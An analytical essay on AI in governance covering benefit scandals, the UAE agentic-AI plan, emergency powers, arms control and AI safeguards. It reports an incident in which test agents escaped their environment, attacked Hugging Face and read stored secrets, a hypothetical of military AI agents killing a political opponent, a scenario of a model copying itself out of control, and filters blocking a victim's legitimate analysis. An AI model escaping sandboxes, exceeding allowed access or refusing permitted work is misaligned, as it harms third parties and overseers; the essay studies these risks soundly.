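In the Netherlands, parents could receive money for childcare in advance and account for it later. The tax authority interpreted the law so strictly that a small error could cost a family the whole year's benefit. A parent who couldn't document €200 of the €10,000 they had received might have to repay it all. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to choose which claims to investigate, and the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then reviewed the claims it selected, but its output didn't include the reasons for selecting a particular family.

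In an April 2026 article criticising automated government, former UNESCO official Ramos and former Slovenian digital affairs minister Stojmenova Duh say that Dutch authorities wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many lost their savings or homes. The article adds that the state took more than 2,000 of their children into care, though this figure alone can't show how many would have stayed at home if their families had not been told to repay benefits. It dates the accusations to 2021, when the Dutch government resigned over them, but most were made years earlier.

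Parents could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict interpretation until October 2019. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. That year one of the authority's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't act on the memo, and parliament learned of it only in 2020. Correction took about seven years, counting from 2013, and many families waited longer for compensation.

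Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts with simple averaging, not AI in the modern sense. Welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly totals, so the software divided the year's income by 26. For example, a student might have no job and claim benefits for the first half of the year, then earn A$2,000 a fortnight and claim nothing in the second half. The software would divide the yearly total of A$26,000 evenly and calculate earnings of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits. Unless the student could find payslips to disprove this, the government would demand money back.

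Officials had used averaging before, but had also checked with employers. Without that check, the number of notices rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh put the supposed debts at A$1.7 billion across 433,000 people between 2015 and 2019, and mention mothers who testified that their sons had killed themselves after receiving notices.

Here too, people objected early, starting with government lawyers who warned before the scheme began that it would need a change in the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that the calculation couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal these decisions, which kept the question out of the courts. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before conceding a test case in the Federal Court, and promised refunds in 2020. A Royal Commission concluded in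 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

The two cases complicate the idea that people act as a check on unlawful orders. Lawyers in both countries recognised the problem, but they could only advise, and the letters could go out without their agreement. Under a manual system, thousands of caseworkers would have had to make the accusations themselves, and some might have noticed that the debts made no sense. But they might also have just followed the rule, as many Dutch officials did.

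Today's AI could have avoided some of these mistakes, for example by reading a student's payslips or flagging that somebody with no job in March can't have earned a salary that month. But it couldn't have made ministers listen to legal advice, and a system that wrote persuasive explanations for a false debt might have been harder to challenge than a crude one.

### Half of a government in two years

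The United Arab Emirates plans to delegate far more to AI. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. The Dubai Media Office's official text, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, adds that the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they make the change.

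It doesn't explain when a service counts as having moved. This matters because a permit office where software drafts letters for a clerk is very different from one where software refuses the permit. Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of a finance company, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50 percent is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many users. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still prevent AI from deciding complex cases alone.

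The first agents appeared in May, for tax audits, procurement, customer service and technical support. They sound more like assistants than decision-makers. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for human staff, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* reports that the Cabinet also approved training for 80,000 federal employees and a first list of services to convert. One ministry already had about 140 AI assistants, and the government wanted to make complex decisions ten times as fast, according to *Al Gergawi* (2026) from the state news agency, WAM. That ministry and the Presidential Court have since set themselves a higher target of 75 percent, Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*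 reports.

In November 2026, seven months into the two years, the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform for building agents. The strategy aims to at least halve the time government operations take. From March 2027, people will be able to deal with the government through a single assistant, Mira, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reported that two days after the approval, the government named 17 companies and other partners that would supply the platform.

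These announcements mostly consist of launches and targets. To judge the plan, an outsider would need to know how many decisions the agents make without a person, how often the agents are wrong, and how many people appeal successfully. A target such as improving the accuracy of government outputs by 90 percent means little without a published figure for their current accuracy.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They argue that a caseworker's mistake harms one person, while an agent's can harm thousands before anyone notices. Agents also make decisions in sequence, so by the time the harm appears it may be impossible to find the step that caused it. And as with Robodebt, citizens may have to prove that the machine is wrong. They imagine a single mother whose childcare payments stop because an agent flagged her bank account, and whose appeal goes from one automated system to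 another while her rent comes due.

So far this applies more to the plan's stated ambition than to the agents already in use, if those only help staff. Tracing mistakes may also be easier than they suggest, because a government can require an agent to record every step but can't record a clerk's thoughts. Their objection to the incentives is harder to answer. A minister who suspends an agent for making too many errors will score worse on speed, and the government has linked its staff's AI training to promotion, so officials have a reason to keep quiet about problems.

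Courts, journalists and opposition politicians eventually exposed the Dutch and Australian failures. The UAE has no elected national leadership and few independent news outlets, so a similar failure there could last longer. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh worry most about governments that might copy the plan in countries where voters would lose a level of accountability that Emiratis have never had.

Dependence on suppliers is a separate problem. In *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026), Privacy International asks who controls the models behind public services and what happens to the data. According to the article, even Consult, whose own code is public, runs on an OpenAI model. The UAE's strategy addresses part of this problem by aiming to keep at least 90 percent of its agents within secure government infrastructure. That would make it harder for a foreign company to switch the agents off or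 see citizens' records, but it would also give the government more complete control over the agents.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The governments in the benefit scandals had not set out to repress the people they harmed. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examines a government that bought AI for political control. The paper combines records of facial recognition contracts in China with data on local unrest from news reports.

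Simply comparing the two would be misleading. Cities with many protests might buy more cameras, which could make it look as if cameras cause protests. Cities that buy cameras might also be richer or have better police. The economists therefore used the weather. People are more likely to gather outdoors on a fine day than in heavy rain, but the weather is unlikely to affect police purchases in any other way. If purchases rise after weather that encouraged protests, the protests are probably the reason.

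"AI-tocracy" found that local unrest in China led the police to buy more facial recognition. It also found that weather that favours protest produced less unrest where the police had already bought more of the technology. This suggests that the technology discouraged protest, and that the difference wasn't just a result of quiet places buying more of it. The companies that won the contracts later developed more software, including commercial products, and were more likely to export.

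This is the strongest evidence so far that deployed AI can help those in power resist public pressure, but it has limits. The data only include protests that reached the news, so the study would overstate the effect if surveillance also made reporting harder. Fewer protests in one city also don't show that the national government would have fallen without the cameras. Facial recognition only identifies people, and police officers still have to arrest them, so they remain a human check, although each officer can now do more.

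The commercial result is a reason to expect the effect to spread to other countries. If one government's spending on repression helps a company improve its products, the company may sell them to governments that have never had the money or expertise to develop their own.

### Decisions about catastrophic risks

Evidence about AI in routine administration is plentiful because the work repeats. A tax office handles thousands of similar returns, and someone can usually check later whether its decisions were right. Public records contain almost no comparable evidence about AI in decisions on pandemics, nuclear weapons or dangerous AI systems.

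Secrecy is one reason so few cases are published. The US inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and other agencies don't have to report uses that concern national security. Brookings cites *Wall Street Journal* reports that the Defense Department used Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. If so, AI has already played a part in a decision with very high stakes, but the public can't tell whether it chose targets, summarised documents or did something else. The shortage of published cases is therefore poor evidence that governments aren't using AI for such decisions.

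The public examples are modest. According to Global Government Forum, South Korea's science ministry has an AI agent that collects news about AI from other countries and sends it to the relevant agencies each morning so they can respond to global issues sooner. This is close to the strategic awareness tools that Forethought proposes. The ministry could test the agent by recording each time an agency first learns of a problem from it, and whether the agency acts earlier as a result.

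Success at routine work may not carry over to catastrophic risks. Consult can assign hundreds of replies to the wrong theme and still rank the themes about right, because many of the errors cancel out or affect minor themes. But in an outbreak, one misfiled report might be the only warning. The Dutch and Australian governments had years to admit they were wrong, and they could repay money, even if they couldn't undo the suffering. A government that acted on a false report of a missile launch might have no chance to correct its mistake.

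## How institutions behave under time pressure

Governments faced time pressure from wars, epidemics and arms races long before AI, and how they responded is evidence about two assumptions in the debate over using AI to speed up governance. People who want faster tools tend to assume that institutions fail to coordinate because they are too slow, while those who fear the tools tend to assume that governments keep the power they gain by acting fast in an emergency.

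### States of emergency and democratic decline

A state of emergency lets a government bypass some of the usual limits on its power, for example by issuing decrees that have the force of law. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

Lührmann and Rooney explained an earlier version of the method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They compared records of declared emergencies with 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down, allowing for differences such as economic development and inequality. Some of the cases were coups, but in most an elected ruler gradually removed constraints. The cases came from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem)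 in Gothenburg, which asks more than 3,000 experts to assess individual countries.

The 75 percent estimate seems to depend a good deal on the method of analysis. *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the first edition of Lührmann and Rooney's paper, gave 59 percent for the same number of democracies over the same years. The 75 percent is also a relative increase. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, a 75 percent increase would raise it to 3.5 percent, and the great majority of emergencies would still pass without a decline.

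It is also unclear whether emergencies or democratic decline comes first. Lührmann and Rooney called emergencies both a symptom of decline and an accelerator of it. An invented example shows how large the correlation could be if emergencies were only a symptom. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 democracies have leaders who want to stay in power by any means. Ten percent of those democracies decline, compared with 1 percent of the others, whether or not there is an emergency. Half of the ambitious leaders declare an emergency, as do a quarter of the others. Of the 300 democracies with an emergency, 12 decline (4 percent), compared with 16 of the 700 without one (2.3 percent). Democracies with an emergency are therefore 75 percent more likely to decline, even though the emergencies caused none of the decline. Controlling for income and inequality wouldn't remove this correlation, because neither measures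 a leader's intentions.

Individual cases suggest that emergencies themselves do some of the damage to democracy. After the failed coup of 2016, President Erdoğan of Turkey used emergency decrees to dismiss more than 140,000 people and close 1,500 civil society groups. This would have been much harder through parliament and the courts, though he might have found another way. The Israel Democracy Institute compared five formerly stable democracies that declined, and found that their leaders also used ordinary laws to gain similar powers and talk of urgency to make extreme measures seem necessary. Because the comparison covered only democracies that declined, it can't show how often emergencies end harmlessly.

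### A test in nearly every country at once

Covid-19 was a better test because it reached nearly every country within a few months, whatever its leader wanted. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) report that 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency by 10 May 2020. They found that the most important factor in these decisions was how much extra power the constitution gave the government in an emergency, and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant.

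That result is less damning than it sounds, because severity in the spring of 2020 is a poor measure of what governments feared. Many acted before the virus had spread, to keep it from spreading. Some governments' behaviour is harder to excuse. Serbia's constitution requires parliament to confirm a state of emergency, but the government banned gatherings of more than 100 people four days before declaring one, and then argued that parliament couldn't meet. Other governments avoided declaring an emergency at all. India imposed a nationwide lockdown through executive decrees without involving its parliament, so a count of formal emergencies leaves out some of the largest transfers of power.

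Early in the pandemic, V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* warned that 48 countries had a high risk of democratic decline. V-Dem then tracked 144 countries for abuses such as emergency measures with no time limit, restrictions on the media and excessive limits on legislatures. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic Backsliding*, reported how many countries fell into each group:

| Violations of democratic standards | April–June 2020 | April–June 2021 |
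|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 |
| Major | 37 | 19 |

The improvement shows that many governments gave up excessive powers while the virus was still spreading, but not that democracy had recovered, because the index covers only responses to Covid. Kolvani and colleagues concluded that the worst fears hadn't come true, although many countries still had emergency measures with no end date. V-Dem's researchers also found no relationship between violations and Covid death rates, which undermines the excuse that governments had to break the rules to save lives.

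Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* (Kneuer and Wurster, 2023). In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date, though Ethiopia, Chad and Somalia, which were not democracies, did. Kneuer and Wurster conclude that democracies mostly reversed their restrictions fairly quickly, and that the pandemic worsened existing weaknesses.

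Courts made a difference where governments obeyed them. In Lesotho, the prime minister dissolved parliament in March 2020, but the High Court ruled in April that this was illegal, and parliament went back to work. In El Salvador, judges ruled three times against arbitrary detentions under the Covid rules, but President Bukele defied the rulings and later organized a purge of the judges. There was a similar pattern in international law, which allows a state to formally announce that it is suspending certain rights. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that these announcements helped limit abuse in states where democracy wasn't already declining, but didn't always do so where it was.

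The risk that an emergency will entrench power is real when a government already wants to escape the limits on its power, but smaller than people fear under other governments. Planners can't always tell in advance which kind of government they are dealing with, and a tool bought by a careful government may pass to a less careful successor.

### Powers that governments gave back

South Africa declared a state of disaster in March 2020 and ended it on 4 April 2022, and the last regulations lapsed that June. The health minister had published draft rules that would have made some of the powers available in future health crises, but the public reaction was so hostile that they never took effect. *Public health and democratic governance* concludes that the executive's pandemic role left no lasting institutions, though the government had chosen a type of emergency that gave parliament less influence.

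Canada was much faster. On 14 February 2022, the government used its Emergencies Act for the first time, to break up protests that had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. It revoked the emergency nine days later. The law required an inquiry, which concluded in early 2023 that the government had met the legal standard, Global News reported. But in January 2024 a court ruled the declaration unreasonable, according to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024). The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld that ruling on 16 January 2026.

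The courts took almost four years to settle whether nine days of emergency were lawful. During the emergency, banks froze accounts under an order that the appeal court later called "ad hoc and fraught with confusion". The protesters got their accounts back because the government chose to end the emergency. A government that chose to continue it could have done a great deal before the courts settled the matter.

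Checks on power can also work quickly. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, members of parliament climbed fences to reach the chamber and voted to lift it less than three hours later. He complied before dawn. If parliament had needed a week to meet, soldiers might have had time to make the vote irrelevant.

The studies of emergencies measured extra powers, not speed. A government can use extra powers slowly, and a health ministry can act within hours under ordinary law. Checks do seem to slow governments somewhat. Kneuer and Wurster cite research in which democracies reacted to the pandemic more slowly, on average, than autocracies. But the Korean case suggests that the danger depends less on the government's absolute speed than on its speed relative to the people who can stop it.

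### Two nuclear treaties

Arms control is a good field for studying the harm caused by slowness, because the stakes are high and the dates are public. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. New START limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

| Stage | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| From first talks to signature | 72 months (November 1981 to December 1987) | 11 months (May 2009 to April 2010) |
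| From signature to entry into force | 6 months | 10 months |
| From entry into force to first inspections | 1 month | 2 months |

Political disagreement, rather than the search for wording, took up much of the six years of INF negotiations. In July 1982, the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the Jura mountains, but both governments rejected it. The Soviet delegation left the talks in November 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and negotiations on these weapons resumed only in March 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev removed the main obstacle in February 1987, when he stopped insisting that an agreement on the missiles wait for one on space weapons. The treaty was ready just over nine months later.

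Better drafting, translation and analysis could have shortened those nine months more easily than any other part of the process, but halving them would have cut the total time by about 6 percent. A mediator that found possible deals instantly would have added little, since two people had already found one on a walk. It might have helped more by showing each government what the other would really accept, but both had reasons to hide that.

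New START was negotiated faster because an earlier treaty, signed in 1991, had already given the two countries trained inspectors, agreed definitions and standard forms for exchanging data. Ratification then took almost as long as negotiation because senators were bargaining over money for the American arsenal and over missile defence. They could have read the treaty in a day, so an AI summary would not have led them to settle sooner.

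The delay still did harm, because neither country could inspect the other's weapons for 16 months. The 1991 treaty expired in December 2009, and inspections under New START didn't begin until April 2011. Relations were fairly good and nothing went wrong, but a gap like that would matter far more in a field where capabilities double within months.

Setting up inspections was the quickest stage for both treaties, but that is a poor guide to how long it would take for AI. Missiles are large, and each side already had satellites to count them. The United States also created its inspection agency in January 1988, while the Senate was still considering the INF Treaty. Inspectors of an AI agreement would need methods that don't yet exist for checking training runs, and research on those methods could start before anyone agrees on terms. Faster technical work might help more at this stage than at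 any other.

### Delays in 2026

Several events in 2026 show how delays arise around AI itself. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when the agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

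Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had also affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI discovered an attack on a software store in its own network. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

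The table sorts this and other delays by cause. It measures some of them from 28 July, when AI company employees published a letter on the pace of AI development. That date is only a convenient starting point, since people had raised the same worry for years.

| Delay | Dates in 2026 | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the end of the main attack to Hugging Face's disclosure | 13 to 16 July | 3 days | Nobody knew the full story |
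| From disclosure until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents | 16 to 20 July | 4 days | Nobody knew, because each company held part of the evidence |
| From OpenAI's first public statement to the detailed reports | 21 July to 26 August | 36 days | Partly investigation, partly that somebody knew and did not tell |
| From access to Australia's Medicare system until the government heard of it | 18 June to 10 September | 84 days | Nobody knew, or somebody knew and did not tell |
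| From the employees' letter to a US–China dialogue on AI | 28 July to 25 September | 59 days | The parties could not agree |
| From the employees' letter to a voluntary White House accord | 28 July to 29 September | 63 days | Those in charge did not want binding rules |
| From the signing of Illinois' audit law to the first audits | July 2026 to 2028 | At least 17 months | Those in charge chose a late start |

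The four days between disclosure and discovery are the clearest case for faster tools. Software that compared the credentials and network addresses in both companies' records might have found the match in minutes. But both companies would have had to share their records, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its own agents were the attackers.

Even the delays before anyone knew about the incident were partly a matter of choice. A heading in OpenAI's technical report (2026) states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, but the agents in the test ran without them. Axios reported that there had been warning signs for weeks. According to The Record, Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. The models could have done the analysis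 quickly enough, but nobody had arranged in advance for the victim of an attack to use them.

The weeks before the detailed reports are harder to judge. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth account, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI was still investigating with outside advisers, and publishing too early can spread mistakes or help other attackers. But a company that has just discovered an embarrassing failure also has self-interested reasons to wait. The outside reviewers can't settle the question because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91 pages don't cover how the company handled the earlier warnings or what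 it did after the attack.

The two dates alone don't explain the 84 days in the Australian case. Whoever was responsible may have discovered the access in September, in which case better monitoring would have helped. If they already knew in June, the government needed a law requiring them to report it, and a faster detection system would have been the wrong remedy.

The response to Covid was delayed in the same two ways. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* contrasts Wuhan, where officials suppressed information about the outbreak, with the United States, where information circulated freely but the Trump administration ignored the danger for a long time. An early-warning system that read public sources might have got around the suppression in Wuhan, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the American delay, because the administration had already been warned.

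AI can do even less about political delays. Software that finds acceptable terms may help negotiators for the United States and China, but their dialogue is only an agreement to keep talking. Six technology companies were able to sign the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors quickly because it is voluntary. Illinois legislators may have had a good reason for the late start, since auditors need time to develop standards and hire staff. AI could shorten that work, but it couldn't bring the date forward if legislators chose it to protect companies from costs.

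The causes in the table are judgments, and several delays have more than one cause. The table includes only incidents that became public, not those that people successfully kept secret, so it makes secrecy look rarer than it is.

### Planning the response beforehand

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what everyone should do when prevention fails. A company may have promised to stop a release if a model passes some danger threshold, but other companies, cloud providers and electricity operators don't know what the company will do next and would have to find out during the crisis.

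He proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further. Each company, agency and infrastructure operator would then file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry would compare the plans, look for gaps and contradictions, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or public computing power. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if their plan's trigger occurred and they did nothing.

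A plan for the events of July might have read: "If another company reports an attack by AI agents, and we are running agents in hacking tests, we will compare our records with theirs within six hours." Every company running such tests would then have checked its records without anyone needing to suspect OpenAI, and the four days could have shrunk to one. A second plan could have given victims access to models without the usual filters.

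Older fields already plan for emergencies. The International Health Regulations require a state to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to argue about terms during one. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the owners and operators in each infrastructure sector through standing channels. Mengesha notes that AI is harder to plan for, because its failures don't fall into clear categories and there may be no time to learn from a series of small ones.

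Knowing other people's plans can matter even when everyone wants to cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When players didn't know how much would be enough, contributions collapsed, although everyone would have been better off cooperating. A company can use a registry to see that its rivals have promised to act at a certain point, which makes acting less risky, though the registry can't show where the danger threshold lies.

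Countries ignore the health rules, though, and companies could ignore a registry. Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file plans they can't or don't intend to carry out, and that an impressive set of plans could create false confidence. He thinks binding global rules are unrealistic for now and suggests starting with one country or a few willing companies. Regular drills would expose some of the empty promises. If a company claims it can search its records in six hours, the authority can send it a made-up incident on a Sunday night and see how long the search takes.

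## Safeguards and how far they have been tested

Plans and drills can help an institution act quickly, but they do little to stop its leaders from misusing that speed. Proposed safeguards against misuse range from building only the safer tools to making emergency powers expire. Most have seen little use in practice. One was tested publicly in 2026, when Anthropic refused to lift two limits on how the US Defense Department could use its models.

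### Choosing which tools to build

Forethought wants to speed up only "defense-favoured" coordination tools, which aid protection more than abuse. It argues that these tools are useful enough that somebody will build them anyway, and that careful developers who start early can influence which versions spread. It also thinks people may need such tools to escape a race between AI companies and to organise against plotters, whom the tools could also help.

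An AI facilitator whose workings are visible to everyone is of little use to people planning a coup. Forethought lists transparent facilitation and widely available charter software among the tools with low potential for misuse. Confidential negotiation and monitoring are riskier because they let people coordinate in secret. But rival states need that secrecy too, so transparency is weakest as a safeguard for the tools that could help most with a treaty between them.

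Forethought says it hasn't seen anyone convincingly analyze which versions are best. It also worries about less obvious harms. People who now have to be considerate because they depend on others' goodwill might stop being considerate if software arranged their deals. Small groups might also gain power relative to states, which could be good or bad depending on the groups.

This way of choosing tools has not been tested, though a modest trial is possible. Volunteers could play a game in which some try to seize control of an organisation and others try to expose them, with and without a given tool. A tool that regularly helped the plotters would be a poor candidate for funding. Even a well-designed tool can lose its safeguards, because a new owner can switch off the public log, and anyone can copy open-source code and remove the log from their copy.

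### Spreading access

A second safeguard is to give legislatures, courts, auditors and opposition parties AI as good as the executive's. It addresses the danger that a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems, one of three dangers in Forethought's analysis of coups. The United States has partly adopted this safeguard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* notes that congressional offices mostly use the same commercial products as the public. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, also announced an agreement to supply all three branches with Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for government. But the General Services Administration is part of the executive, so a president could press it to end such a deal. A legislature with its own budget and contracts would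 be safer.

Buying AI systems from several suppliers keeps an institution from depending on one company, but it protects against mistakes only if the systems make different ones. Suppose a ministry puts each question to three AI advisers and follows the majority, and each adviser is wrong 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7 percent of the time. If all three run on the same model and give the same answers, the majority is still wrong 5 percent of the time.

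Different models may still share some errors, perhaps because they learned from similar text. If all three make the same mistake on 2 percent of questions and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 2.3 percent of the time. Adding more models that share these mistakes could not bring the majority's error rate below 2 percent.

A ministry could measure how much the models' errors overlap before buying, by giving each model a few thousand old cases with known answers. Two models with independent error rates of 5 percent would both fail on 0.25 percent of the cases, while two of the advisers with shared errors would both fail on about 2.1 percent. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that because offices in every branch rely on the same few models, a handful of companies could influence all of them with very slight nudges. But testing on old cases wouldn't detect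 a nudge that affected only next year's budget debate.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of loyal AI agent. An "AI henchman" serves its principal, the person it works for, and treats the law only as a source of risk. It might avoid minor offences, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it would commit a serious crime if its principal stood to gain and would probably get away with it. A law-following AI is also loyal but refuses to break the law for its principal.

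In one of the article's hypothetical cases, a president who is behind in the polls orders military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. The order reaches the agents through an AI adviser, so no officer has a chance to refuse it.

The article proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the framework's central innovation and looks for existing analogues, including one in Spanish law. Nobody would have to translate statutes into code, because current models can read ordinary legal language. The agents wouldn't have to obey every law perfectly. Core criminal and constitutional law matters most, and an agent could sometimes take an action that might turn out to be illegal. In high-stakes settings, especially government, anyone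 deploying an agent would first have to show that it follows the law.

The evidence that this would work is thin. *Law-Following AI* cites tests in which GPT-4 (2023) applied legal rules correctly 82 percent of the time but recalled them correctly only 59 percent of the time. Newer models should do better, but knowing the law doesn't show that a model will obey it, since an AI henchman would also need that knowledge to judge what it can get away with. A more useful test would measure whether an agent keeps refusing an unlawful order when a superior rewords it. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models to avoid illegal acts, but *Law-Following AI* says it is unclear how well the models comply. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, therefore want verification before any agent receives government power. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop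 in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) doesn't claim that they reached a consensus.

The agent would judge whether an order is lawful and consult human lawyers in hard cases. But someone has to decide what the law means when lawyers disagree. If the agent follows the interpretation it was trained on, the company that trained it in effect becomes a judge. If the government's lawyers decide, a president needs only one who is willing to write a memo approving the order. Courts have the best claim to decide, but they usually rule after the damage is done. As a compromise, agents could carry out disputed orders that a court could later reverse, such as suspending a contract, and hold back from those it couldn't.

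Law-following AI could also enforce an unjust law more thoroughly than people would. As long as Dutch courts upheld the harsh childcare benefit rule, a law-following agent would have kept demanding repayment from families. A ruler who can change the law can also change what the agent refuses to do. An agent that accepted President Erdoğan's emergency decrees as valid could have processed his mass dismissals overnight. Telling agents to put the constitution above any decree would help only while independent courts could strike decrees down. The safeguard therefore protects much better against a leader who breaks the law than against one who controls the people who make and interpret it.

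### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A company that supplies AI can also refuse a government's demands, as Anthropic did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

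On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military.

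Anthropic sued in two courts because the department relied on two different statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it due process. She found no good reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under the other statute. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the department had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and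 upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The appeals ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of contractors' defence work, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse expected the court to grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

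The department's supporters argue that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations an elected government can carry out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that a supplier with control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. This concern is serious because a commander can't plan around a tool that might refuse halfway through a mission. But Anthropic had disclosed its limits, the department had given the company a Top Secret clearance while those limits were in force, and Anthropic offered to help the department switch suppliers. Anthropic now argues that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

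The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The department can choose a supplier that accepts its terms without trying to ruin one that refuses them. Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's right to choose.
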